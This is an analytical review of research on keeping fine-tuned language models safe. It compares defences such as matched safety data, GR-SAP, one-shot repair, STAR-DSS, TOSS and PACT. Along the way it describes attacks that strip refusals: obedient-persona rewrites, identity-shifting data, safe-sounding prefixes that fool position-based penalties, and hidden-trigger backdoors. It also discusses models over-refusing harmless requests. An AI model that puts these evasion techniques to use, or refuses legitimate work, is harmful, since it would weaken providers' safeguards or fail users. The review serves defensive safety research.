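Lisa reduced accuracy more on a harder task, the maths problems in GSM8K. Accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9% for Llama-2 and from 6.6% to 2.4% for OPT, a smaller model, although it rose from 24.3% to 28.0% for Mistral-7B. The harmful score fell by at least ten points for all three models.

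Lisa also worked well with a content filter. In a test where 10% to 100% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the average harmful score was 45.9% with neither protection, 39.9% with Lisa, 39.1% with the filter and 34.2% with both. The filter missed about 8% of harmful examples, and Lisa seems to have countered much of their effect.

### Matching the format of the customer's data

Safety examples help less when they look different from the requests the model will receive. When Bianchi and colleagues trained models on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" instead of instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house," the models complied more often with harmful instructions.

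A malicious customer can exploit this gap. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reworded seven ordinary datasets, including GSM8K and PIQA, a set of questions on everyday physical tasks. They made three versions of each. One gave the model the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" persona from Qi and colleagues' experiment, another turned each question into an instruction with a full answer, and the third did both. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any version. For six of the seven datasets, at least one version raised the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat by 25 points or more.

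Standard safety examples may not stop this because the model can learn to refuse requests in one format and comply in another. Eiras and colleagues' solution, called Paraphrase, uses another language model to rewrite the safety examples in the format and style of samples from the customer's data. If the customer's data consist of multiple-choice questions, for instance, a safety example might become a multiple-choice question about burglary with a refusal as its answer. The model is then trained on both compliance and refusal in the customer's format, so it has to use the content of a request to decide whether to refuse.

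The researchers also tested this through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, training GPT-3.5 on PIQA with 10% safety data. The table shows the ASR on AdvBench.

| Format of PIQA data | No safety data | Standard safety data | Matched safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.19% | 0% | 0% |
| Obedient persona | 55.96% | 23.85% | 0% |
| Instructions | 29.42% | 0% | 0% |
| Instructions with persona | 28.27% | 12.12% | 0% |

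Matching the format mattered most when the data contained the persona. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1% of matched safety data usually brought the ASR below 5%. Other kinds of safety data sometimes left it above 40%, even when they made up half of the mix. Matched safety data also worked when the customer's data combined all three disguises. In that test, the ASR was 7.5% without safety data, 27.9% with standard safety data and 0% with matched data.

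Matched safety data usually had little effect on accuracy, but it lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.1% to 68.9% when the model trained on PIQA rewritten as instructions. Standard safety data lowered it to 20.9%. Llama-2 also refused more XSTest prompts with matched data than with other safety data, though fewer than the 78% it refused before fine-tuning.

Customers who kept the original formats didn't need the protection in this experiment, because training on any of the seven datasets left Llama-2's ASR on AdvBench at 0%. The 0% result depends on the training settings. Eiras and colleagues trained for one epoch, whereas He and colleagues trained the same model for five epochs on 100 GSM8K problems and measured an ASR of 41.0%.

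The provider has to repeat the rewriting step for every customer, and Eiras and colleagues warn that customers could write training examples to mislead the model that does the rewriting. The model might then produce safety examples in the wrong format or replace the refusals with harmful answers.

### Safety data written by the model

The natural choice of safety data would be the examples that first taught the model to refuse. Developers rarely publish them, so people who fine-tune an open-weight model often turn to public datasets. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, found that this can do more harm than adding nothing. They propose having the model write its own safety data, in five steps:

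1. The model writes requests on a list of safety topics.
2. The model answers them.
3. A filter drops near-duplicates, off-topic requests and text that is unusually predictable or unpredictable.
4. A guardrail model finds the unsafe answers.
5. Safe answers replace the unsafe ones.

The guardrail usually flags less than 10% of the answers. Fang and colleagues call these the difficult cases and make them half of the safety data when there are enough of them.

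They fine-tuned four models on each of five tasks, including maths and medical questions, with safety data making up 10% of the mix. The table shows the average share of harmful answers on four sets of safety requests. Aegis is another publicly available safety dataset.

| Safety data | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
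| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| GR-SAP | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

Adding BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe. One plausible explanation is that a model's answers become closer in quality to those it trains on, so mediocre safety data make a well-aligned model less safe. The Lisa experiment fits this explanation, since about a third of its model's answers were harmful after alignment with BeaverTails. Differences in the quality of safety data may also help explain why head-to-head tests of this method have produced conflicting results.

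Fang and colleagues justify GR-SAP by arguing that the data it generates can stand in for the original safety data. The KL divergence between the two datasets splits into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(C_s\,\|\,\hat C)=D_{\text{KL}}(D_s\,\|\,\hat D)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mu_s(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

C_s is the original safety data and Ĉ is the generated data. The first term on the right measures how much the generated requests (D̂) differ from the original ones (D_s). The second measures how much the model's own answers (P_θ) differ from the original answers (μ_s). The researchers expect the second term to be small because safety training taught the model to imitate the original answers.

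The argument could be checked only on OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the generated requests scored 0.455 for similarity to the original data and the generated answers scored 0.646. Three public datasets averaged 0.293 for requests and 0.244 for answers. The generated data are clearly closer to the original, but 0.455 is too low to support the paper's description of the difference in requests as "minimal".

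The argument also fails to explain the results on Llama 3. It applies to the model's own unrevised answers, and adding those barely helped, with a harmful score of 5.91% compared with 6.28% for no safety data. Filtering the requests and removing the unsafe answers gave 4.99%, and revising those answers gave 0.58%. Most of the improvement came from answers that Llama 3 would not have written itself, so for this model GR-SAP adds to the old safety training more than it preserves it. On OLMo 2, which was safer to begin with, the unrevised data worked almost as well as the revised data, and both did slightly better than the original safety data.

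The revised answers could also cause over-refusal. In one example, Llama 3 wrote a request for a vivid description of a murder scene for a crime novel, then agreed to help. Fang and colleagues treat the agreement as a failure, but many novelists would consider the request reasonable. They measured harmful answers and task accuracy, which would not show a growing tendency to refuse such requests. Accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point, although Mistral's fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to.

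Adding more of this data eventually made the models less safe. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 0.86% of the requests in the WildJailbreak set when safety data made up 10% of the mix, and to 8.07% when it made up 30%. The researchers suggest the extra data adds noise. Another possibility is that the difficult cases ran out, leaving the larger mix with a smaller share of the revised answers that had helped Llama 3 most.

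### Helpful answers instead of refusals

Safety data can also consist of ordinary helpful answers. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) use them to counter emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves harmfully across many subjects. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm when someone asks an everyday question about their life.

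Their method, Interleaving++, chooses answers that an aligned model finds likely and misaligned models find unlikely. The researchers first train several misaligned models on bad examples from subjects other than the customer's. They then take a large set of ordinary requests and answers and compute the average loss per token of each answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta(d)=\frac{-\log p(a\mid q;\theta)}{T}$$

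Here d is an example made up of a request q and an answer a with T tokens. The example's score compares its average loss under the K misaligned models θ′ₖ with its loss under the aligned model θ̂:

$$s_d=\frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_{\theta'_k}(d)-\mathcal{L}_{\hat\theta}(d)}{\mathcal{L}_{\hat\theta}(d)+\varepsilon}$$

Suppose an answer has a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model. If its average loss under the misaligned models is 1.6, the score is about 0.6, and if that average is 1.1, the score is about 0.1. The small constant ε keeps answers with a very low loss under the aligned model from dominating the ranking. A model would get worse at predicting the highest-scoring answers if it became misaligned, so training on them should help keep it aligned.

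Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Training on these refusals led to more incoherent answers to general questions, so Interleaving++ drops any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" in its first ten words. The requests came from a collection meant to be harmless, so many of the refusals were probably unwarranted, which may partly explain the incoherent answers.

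Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad examples from four fields plus 5% extra data, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to the training. Each table cell shows the share of misaligned answers followed by the share of incoherent ones, both from a single run.

| Bad training data | No added data | Random helpful answers | Interleaving++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% / 18.99% | 0.58% / 14.58% | 0.30% / 13.06% |
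| Legal advice | 25.29% / 22.67% | 2.33% / 19.97% | 0.79% / 15.02% |
| Medical advice | 19.75% / 11.21% | 4.42% / 13.33% | 1.48% / 10.62% |
| Security advice | 26.25% / 19.38% | 1.38% / 26.05% | 1.26% / 14.94% |

Adding randomly chosen helpful answers prevented most of the misalignment. Choosing them carefully reduced it further and made the model's answers more coherent, especially after training on security advice. With Interleaving++, the model could still learn harmless new tasks, such as answering questions in Faroese.

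Interleaving++ does not stop the model from learning the bad examples themselves. After training on bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 52% of medical questions with or without the method. The researchers count this as an advantage because the method doesn't block what the customer is trying to teach, but a provider would still need another defence against harmful medical advice. The main test used everyday questions rather than harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether Interleaving++ preserves refusals.

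### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

A provider can also train the model briefly on safety examples after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues tried this on the Llama and Qwen models whose refusals they had broken with Alpaca data. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the ASR back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although one version of Llama lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

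These numbers are far smaller than in Pham and colleagues' experiment, where 100 safety examples among 20,000 others still left an ASR above 30%. One reason is probably that every update in a repair run pushes towards refusal, with no customer data pushing the other way. Another is that Guo's models had learned to refuse before they were damaged, while Pham's base model had not.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of safety examples to one. Their example pairs the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" with a short refusal, and they trained on it for ten epochs. The table shows the ASR before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after the repair.

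| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% → 95.5% → 0% | 23.6% → 98.5% → 16.4% | 12.1% → 98.8% → 10.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.5% → 7.6% → 0% | 23.6% → 29.4% → 16.4% | 12.1% → 14.5% → 9.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% → 30.9% → 0% | 23.6% → 45.2% → 18.5% | 12.1% → 33.9% → 10.3% |

On the benign datasets, the repair lowered the models' scores on the customer's task by at most 0.3 points. Using more safety examples improved safety only slightly further and noticeably reduced task performance.

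The researchers used an algorithm to select the example from 256 candidates, looking for one that would restore refusals without disturbing the customer's task. Results varied when they tried other examples on a damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat. A refusal about malware left an attack success rate of 16.4%, while two refusals of general requests brought it to 0%.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by comparing gradients. The gradient from one general refusal pointed in largely the same directions as the average gradient over the whole safety set, with an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on one refusal therefore changes the weights much as training on many does. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that refusals depend on a few sensitive directions.

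This quick recovery is good evidence that fine-tuning leaves much of the model's knowledge of harmful requests intact. One refusal about security checks can't teach a model what fraud or hate speech looks like, yet the repaired models refused requests on many such subjects.

It is weaker evidence that the repaired model behaves like the original. All three models in the table ended with a lower ASR than they had before fine-tuning, so the repair may have made them more inclined to refuse in general. Their task scores show that they don't refuse everything, but they could still be refusing harmless requests that contain alarming words. Bianchi and colleagues' models kept their scores on standard tests while over-refusing on XSTest, so a provider should run a test like XSTest before and after the repair.

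It is less clear whether the recovery extends to unfamiliar requests. Zhang and colleagues measured it on HEx-PHI and AdvBench, which consist mostly of direct requests in English. In one test that went further, they trained models to comply with harmful requests that contained a hidden trigger, then repaired them with the usual example, which did not contain the trigger. The ASR on requests with the trigger fell from 92.7% to 0% for Llama and from 82.4% to 18.2% for Mistral.

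However, the experiments on format suggest that safety examples may not protect a model against harmful requests in other formats. Training on harmful questions protected Bianchi's models less against harmful instructions, and standard safety examples often failed against Eiras's persona. A repaired model might therefore refuse a plain request for a phishing email but comply when the request is written in a cipher or embedded in an elaborate role-play.

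Repairing Llama-2-7B-Chat took 0.02 GPU hours, or little more than a minute, so a provider could afford to repeat safety training after every customer's fine-tuning job. The restored refusals are probably no harder to remove than the original ones, however, so the provider would have to repair the model again whenever a customer trains it further.

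## Weighting the loss token by token

Instead of adding safety examples to the customer's data, a provider can control how strongly the model learns from each part of an answer. The ordinary loss is a sum over the answer's tokens, so the provider can give some tokens less weight. It can also add a penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the reference model, the aligned model before fine-tuning. Unlike filtering, these methods don't require the provider to keep or drop a whole example, but it is hard to decide which tokens are risky.

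### Protecting the first few tokens

The simplest rule weights tokens by their position in the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that to 2.1%. Even a base model can continue a refusal, so safety training can get much of its effect just by making the model start one.

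Fine-tuning also damages safety mainly at the first few tokens. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its predictions changed far more there than at later tokens. Six updates raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Their defence slows training at those positions. It replaces the ordinary loss on token t of the answer with

$$\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\left(1+e^{\beta_t\Delta_t}\right),\qquad \Delta_t=\log p_{\text{ref}}(a_t)-\log p_\theta(a_t)$$

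Here p_ref and p_θ are the probabilities that the reference model and the model in training give the token. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta_t\Delta_t}}$$

The two models start out identical, so Δ is 0 and the weight is 1. The weight shrinks as training makes the token more likely, and faster when β is large. Suppose training has raised the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 10%. With β at 2 the weight is 0.02, so training barely raises the probability further, but with β at 0.1 the weight is still 0.89. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

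The table shows their results on Llama-2-7B-Chat with ordinary fine-tuning (left) and with the first-token penalty (right). The task score is ROUGE-1 for summaries and database queries, and accuracy for maths.

| Training data | ASR | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% → 4.6% | – |
| Identity-shifting | 79.5% → 8.1% | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% → 3.2% | 51.7 → 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% → 3.2% | 99.1 → 98.5 |
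| Maths (GSM8K) | 3.3% → 2.0% | 41.7% → 37.4% |

The penalty does not depend on what the text is about, so it worked on identity-shifting data, which content filters often miss. It lowered maths accuracy by four points on this model but did not lower it on Gemma-1.1-7B.

A rule based on position is easy to get around. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, researchers put a safe-sounding sentence in front of every harmful training answer, so the penalty fell mainly on the harmless opening and barely limited how much the harmful text changed the model. After training, the model opened with a refusal and then carried out the request. Only 0.96% of its answers on AdvBench were safe, compared with 3.65% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

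### A guardrail that scores the answer as it grows

The same paper proposes STAR-DSS (Safety Trajectory Assessment of Response, dynamic safety shaping), which uses a guardrail model to find risky parts anywhere in a training answer. The provider splits each answer into chunks of five tokens. It gives the guardrail the request with the first chunk, then the request with the first two chunks, and so on to the end. Each time, it converts the guardrail's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" into a safety score V between 0 and 1, using the formula that filters apply to whole answers.

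In one demonstration, the researchers wrote an answer that refused to help hack a database, then offered a script for the hack, then refused again. The score rose during the opening refusal, dropped sharply at the script and rose again at the end.

The training loss uses V to mix two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k}\sum_{t\in k}\Big[V_k\,\ell_t+(1-V_k)\,\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_t\Big]$$

V_k is the score after chunk k, and ℓ_t is the ordinary loss on token t. KL_t is the KL divergence between the predictions of the model in training and those of the reference model at that position. If the reference model gives "Sorry" 90% and "Sure" 10%, and the model in training gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.51. The weight λ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

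Take an invented answer of three one-token chunks, with a harmful token in the middle and λ at 1:

| Chunk | V | Ordinary loss | KL term | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.145 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.10 × 2.0 + 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.920 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.90 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.920 |

The total loss is 2.985, compared with 4.2 in ordinary training. The model learns the first and third tokens almost as usual. For the second, the ordinary loss counts for only a tenth, and the penalty makes up most of the token's contribution.

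The penalty is necessary because shrinking the ordinary loss might not be enough. The researchers trained with AdamW, which scales each update by the recent size of the gradients. If every answer in a dataset were harmful and every loss term shrank to a twentieth of its size, AdamW would largely cancel the reduction. The penalty pulls the model back whenever it drifts from the reference model.

The penalty probably matters most at the start of an answer. At the first token, the context contains only the harmful request, which the reference model would normally refuse, so the penalty keeps refusal likely and makes the harmful example work somewhat like a safety example. Later in the answer, the context also includes the harmful opening, which makes the reference model less likely to refuse, so the penalty does less to preserve refusal. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful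 answers 42.1% of the time when its answer began with five harmful tokens.

### How well STAR-DSS works

The hardest test fine-tunes Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on PureBad, the wholly harmful dataset, with Granite Guardian-3.1-2B as the guardrail and no safety examples. Higher safety scores are better. For comparison, the table includes Vaccine, which hardens a model before fine-tuning, and Safe LoRA, which corrects the weights afterwards.

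| Method | HEx-PHI safety | AdvBench safety | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.45% | 90.19% | 47.54% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.85% | 3.27% | 47.18% |
| Safe LoRA | 5.45% | 3.88% | 47.17% |
| Vaccine | 10.61% | 10.96% | 9.39% |
| First-token penalty | 35.76% | 51.54% | 46.52% |
| Rejection sampling | 56.36% | 79.23% | 47.26% |
| STAR-DSS | 72.12% | 89.42% | 47.34% |

STAR-DSS came within about three points of the original model on HEx-PHI and one point on AdvBench. The paper reports a 20.41% improvement over rejection sampling, the content filter that drops whole examples. That figure averages the relative gains on HEx-PHI (28.0%, or 15.8 percentage points) and AdvBench (12.9%, or 10.2 percentage points).

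The test on GSM8K with 5% harmful examples is more informative than the test on wholly harmful data because the model also has a task to learn. When all the data is harmful, the best possible outcome is a model that has learned nothing, which a provider could get by rejecting the job. In the GSM8K test, STAR-DSS scored 95.00% on AdvBench, compared with 55.19% for rejection sampling, and solved 36.39% of the maths problems, compared with 32.98% after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers chose λ = 0.5 because it did best in this test, so the result may slightly overstate the method's performance, although λ = 0.25 and λ = 1 did almost as well.

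STAR-DSS trained on the maths problems almost as usual and still preserved refusals on AdvBench, which makes it less likely that maths alone caused the filtered model to do so badly. Maths alone could still be the cause, because STAR-DSS's penalty on the harmful examples could have countered damage from the maths.

The first-token penalty did very badly here, scoring 0.96% on AdvBench and 12.36% in maths. Qi and colleagues' settings may not suit such a small model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models they had used, the penalty reached 95.38% on AdvBench after training on PureBad, compared with 99.81% for STAR-DSS. *Shape it Up!* also lists β for the first token as 0.2 instead of 0.5. If the researchers used 0.2 in the comparison, they weakened the penalty at the position that probably matters most.

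STAR-DSS also worked on other models and datasets. After training on PureBad, Llama-2-7B-Chat kept its original AdvBench score of 99.81%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 73.65% to 86.15%. A penalty for diverging from the reference model shouldn't make a model safer than the reference, and the paper doesn't explain the rise. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 95.96% on AdvBench after training on BeaverTails and 88.46% after training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, two other harmful datasets.

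Changing the guardrail made little difference to STAR-DSS. Its AdvBench score on PureBad ranged from 85.58% to 90.19% across four guardrails, whereas rejection sampling lost 23 points when the researchers replaced Granite Guardian with Llama Guard-3-8B. These results don't support the paper's claim that safety follows the guardrail's miss rate. Llama Guard-3-8B, which missed 18% of PureBad's answers, gave the best score, and Granite Guardian-3.1-8B, which missed 3%, gave the worst. One likely reason the choice of guardrail mattered so little is that STAR-DSS can use a guardrail's score without a firm verdict. An answer with a V of 0.6 passes a filter and trains the model at full strength, but STAR-DSS applies some of the penalty to it.

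Scoring in chunks also protects against mixed answers, because harmless-sounding text at the end of an answer can change the verdict on the whole answer but not the scores of earlier chunks. With misleading text at the end of every harmful answer, STAR-DSS scored 84.62% on AdvBench, compared with 14.81% for rejection sampling. With safe-sounding text at the start, the attack that defeated the first-token penalty, it scored 91.92%. When the training data contained a hidden trigger, it scored 98.85%, compared with 38.08% after ordinary fine-tuning.

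### What the repeated guardrail calls cost

A filter calls the guardrail once per example, but STAR-DSS calls it once per chunk, so a 300-token answer split into five-token chunks needs 60 calls. On a machine with eight Nvidia A40 GPUs, scoring 100 PureBad examples in chunks of that size took 0.43 minutes with the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian and 1.38 minutes with the 8-billion-parameter version. At those rates, 10,000 examples would take about 43 minutes with the smaller model and 2 hours 18 minutes with the larger one. The provider can save the scores and reuse them in every epoch, but it still has to run the reference model during training to calculate the penalty.

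Smaller chunks are slower and only slightly better. In the test with misleading endings, one-token chunks reached 86.92% on AdvBench and five-token chunks reached 82.88%. Scoring PureBad one token at a time took more than four times as long with the smaller guardrail. Chunks of 15 tokens still reached 81.54%.

### What the theorem guarantees

*Shape it Up!* also offers a mathematical guarantee:

$$\text{Harm}(\theta)\ \le\ \text{Harm}(\text{ref})+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}+\delta$$

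Harm is the share of a model's answers that are harmful. ε is the average KL divergence between the trained model's whole answers and the reference model's, and δ is the guardrail's worst-case miss rate on a harmful chunk. The paper presents this as a limit on how much more harmful a model can become under STAR-DSS.

In fact, the limit follows from a standard result that has nothing to do with guardrails. Pinsker's inequality states that the probability of any event under two distributions differs by at most the square root of half their KL divergence. If the event is "the answer is harmful", this gives

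$$\text{Harm}(\theta)\ \le\ \text{Harm}(\text{ref})+\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

The paper's appendix proves this inequality as a step toward the theorem, then doubles the square-root term to simplify the expression. The inequality holds for any model that close to the reference model, however the provider trained it. Adding δ can only loosen the bound, so the guardrail does not strengthen the guarantee.

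The bound also stops being informative at small values of ε. If the reference model is perfectly safe, the theorem's upper bound on the rate of harmful answers reaches 100% at ε = 0.5, and the tighter version does at ε = 2. Because ε adds up over the whole answer, these values correspond to an average divergence of only 0.0025 and 0.01 per token for a 200-token answer. The earlier shift between "Sorry" and "Sure" has a divergence of 0.51 at a single token, which exceeds the theorem's 0.5 limit.

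The miss rate δ causes another problem. The paper defines it as the highest probability of a miss over all harmful chunks. The guardrail is deterministic, so it either always misses a given chunk or never does. If it misses even one possible harmful chunk, δ is 100% and the theorem's bound is uninformative for any ε.

Training might still keep ε small. Another lemma in the appendix puts ε below the average loss divided by the product of λ and the smallest value of 1 − V. In the three-chunk example, this limit is 2.985 divided by 0.05, or about 60, far above the useful range. On a harmless answer, 1 − V is close to zero, so the limit goes towards infinity. The proof also has a gap. The loss measures divergence along the customer's training answers, but the proof treats this as ε, which concerns answers that the trained model writes itself.

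The case for STAR-DSS therefore depends on the experiments, which don't always match what the theorem suggests. Raising the penalty weight λ from 0.5 to 2 lowered the AdvBench score from 95.00% to 82.12%, even though a heavier penalty should keep the model closer to the reference and so make it safer.

The method's main practical limit is that 1 − V is near zero on harmless text, so STAR-DSS reduces to ordinary fine-tuning there. On GSM8K, for example, the average safety score stayed close to 1 throughout the answers. STAR-DSS should therefore do little when a customer's benign data weaken refusals, or against identity-shifting data that the guardrail scores as safe, though the paper includes no tests of either case.

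### Comparing a harmful model with a useful one

Instead of a guardrail, a provider can use two fine-tuned copies of the model to find risky tokens. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried a simpler rule, which was to drop the first five tokens of every answer from the loss. This made the model safer than ordinary fine-tuning did but worse at its task, because the first tokens of many harmless examples contain important content, such as the letter that answers a multiple-choice question.

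Their method, TOSS, trains one copy on harmful examples and another on good examples of the customer's kind of task. It then scores every token in the customer's answers:

$$S_t=\log p_{\text{harmful}}(a_t)-\log p_{\text{task}}(a_t)$$

If the harmful copy gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and the task copy gives it 0.1, the score is 1.79. For "washer" in an answer about a dripping tap, if the harmful copy gives 0.3 and the task copy gives 0.5, the score is −0.51. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together and removes the highest-scoring 10% from the loss. Those tokens remain as context for later ones, but the model isn't trained to produce them.

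Ranking tokens across the whole dataset matters because risk varies so much between examples. Harmful examples lost a much larger share of their tokens than harmless ones, many of which lost almost none. When the researchers instead removed the same share of tokens from every answer, safety was much worse.

In the main experiment, they used LoRA to fine-tune two Llama models on 90,000 general instructions mixed with 22,000 harmful examples. The headline results are win rates, which show how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to that of an ordinarily fine-tuned model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TOSS won 87.5% of the comparisons on HEx-PHI, against 68.8% for SEAL, the filter with a learned ranker. A win only means that the answer was better than one from a badly damaged model. The ASR on HEx-PHI gives a less flattering picture:

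| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.96% | 87.57% |
| SEAL | 73.93% | 82.42% |
| TOSS | 54.54% | 58.78% |
| TOSS-Pro | 43.63% | 59.09% |

TOSS was clearly better than SEAL, but the models still complied with about half of the harmful requests. The true rates may be lower, because Li and colleagues measured compliance by searching for refusal phrases, which can miss refusals worded differently. In one of their examples, the TOSS model replies "Oh no, little one!" and changes the subject. Under GPT-4-style judging on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3 averaged 4.18 after ordinary fine-tuning, 2.72 with TOSS and 2.09 with TOSS-Pro.

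Some of the remaining harm may come from the 10% limit on removed tokens, since about a fifth of the examples were harmful. At that limit, TOSS improved the model's performance on the task. Removing more tokens made the model safer but eventually hurt its performance. In a separate test on maths mixed with harmful examples, the model solved 62.97% of GSM8K problems with TOSS, compared with 58.59% after ordinary fine-tuning.

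TOSS depends heavily on the harmful copy. When the researchers trained the copy on 1,300 harmful examples, TOSS had a win rate of about 70% on HEx-PHI with Llama-2. The win rate fell to 56% with 1,000 examples and 44% with 500, which is worse than ordinary fine-tuning. TOSS-Pro fixes this by adding the customer's examples with the highest-scoring tokens to the harmful copy's training data and training the copy further. After two rounds, the win rate was about 74% for all three initial dataset sizes. This probably works only when the customer's data contain harmful examples for the copy to learn from.

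Token selection helped much less on data without openly harmful content. Li and colleagues mixed 400 identity-shifting examples and some of He and colleagues' most damaging benign examples into the general instructions. TOSS won 55.8% of the comparisons on HEx-PHI, and SEAL won 55.6%. TOSS did better than SEAL on a second set of harmful requests (57.6% against 51.8%) and on the customer's task, but even there its lead over ordinary fine-tuning was modest.

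TOSS requires training two extra LoRA models and running both over the customer's data. A provider can reuse the token selection for other models that use the same tokenizer. The selection made for Llama-3-8B also helped two smaller Llama models, with win rates of 69.9% and 66.9% on HEx-PHI.

### Holding on to the words of a refusal

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, look for safety-related tokens in the model's vocabulary instead of in the training answers. Their method, PACT, protects the model's confidence in the words it uses to refuse. To find those words, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to harmful requests and compared its predictions at every step with those of the base model. They picked the 50 tokens whose probability rose most, on average, from the base model to the instruction-tuned one. The list includes "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also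 "or" and the comma.

In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, making these tokens more likely cut the ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Completely blocking the safety tokens raised the ASR only to 41.5%, so the model could often avoid harmful answers without them. Wang and colleagues conclude that safe behaviour depends strongly on these tokens, but the blocking result only weakly supports that. The boosting result is stronger evidence, although they didn't check whether the boosted model also refused harmless requests.

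PACT adds a penalty to the ordinary loss at every position in the answer. The penalty is a KL divergence over the 50 tokens only, and it pulls the model towards this target:

$$q(v)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)\,d(v)}{\sum_{v'}p_{\text{ref}}(v')\,d(v')}$$

d(v) is the average rise in token v's probability from the earlier comparison. Suppose the reference model gives "I" and "can" equal probability, and their values of d are 0.03 and 0.01. The target then splits probability between them 75 to 25. As the formula is written, the penalty is not zero even when the two models are identical. It pushes the model to favour the most refusal-like tokens more than the reference model did. That might make the model safer than it started but also increase over-refusal, which the researchers didn't measure.

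PACT also accounts for the reference model becoming a worse guide once its context includes a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer. At each position, it runs the reference model twice, once with the request and once with only the answer so far, and blends the two sets of scores. The version without the request gets more weight when the model in training spreads its probability over many safety tokens, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of uncertainty about how to refuse. That weight stays between about 0.27 and 0.73 for the early tokens and fades later in the answer.

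They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones, and retested Qi and colleagues' first-token penalty for comparison. Each cell shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, then task accuracy.

| Training | Maths (GSM8K) | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% / 56.6% | 7.0% / 87.2% | 7.0% / 83.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.5% / 81.7% | 95.0% / 95.9% | 95.0% / 89.9% |
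| First-token penalty | 80.0% / 56.0% | 45.5% / 92.3% | 45.5% / 89.3% |
| PACT | 29.5% / 80.9% | 20.5% / 92.8% | 13.5% / 89.1% |

PACT preserved far more refusals than the first-token penalty and kept nearly all the improvement in maths, which the first-token penalty eliminated. But the model was still less safe than it had been originally, and after maths training its ASR was four times the starting figure. Results varied between models. After the same maths training, the ASR fell from 9.5% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but rose from 0% to 14.5% for Gemma-2-9B.

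The title credits a few tokens with this success, but the paper's own breakdown points elsewhere. Wang and colleagues added the parts of PACT one at a time and measured the ASR on HarmBench after training on news topics with 10% harmful data:

| Penalty | ASR |
|---|---|
| All tokens in the vocabulary | 73.0% |
| Only the 50 safety tokens | 69.0% |
| With weights for importance | 51.5% |
| With the reference model's view without the request | 10.5% |
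| With that view fading over the answer | 13.5% |

Limiting the penalty to 50 tokens barely helped. By far the largest improvement came from hiding the harmful request from the reference model. The researchers didn't try hiding the request while penalizing the whole vocabulary, so the 50-token limit may not be essential.

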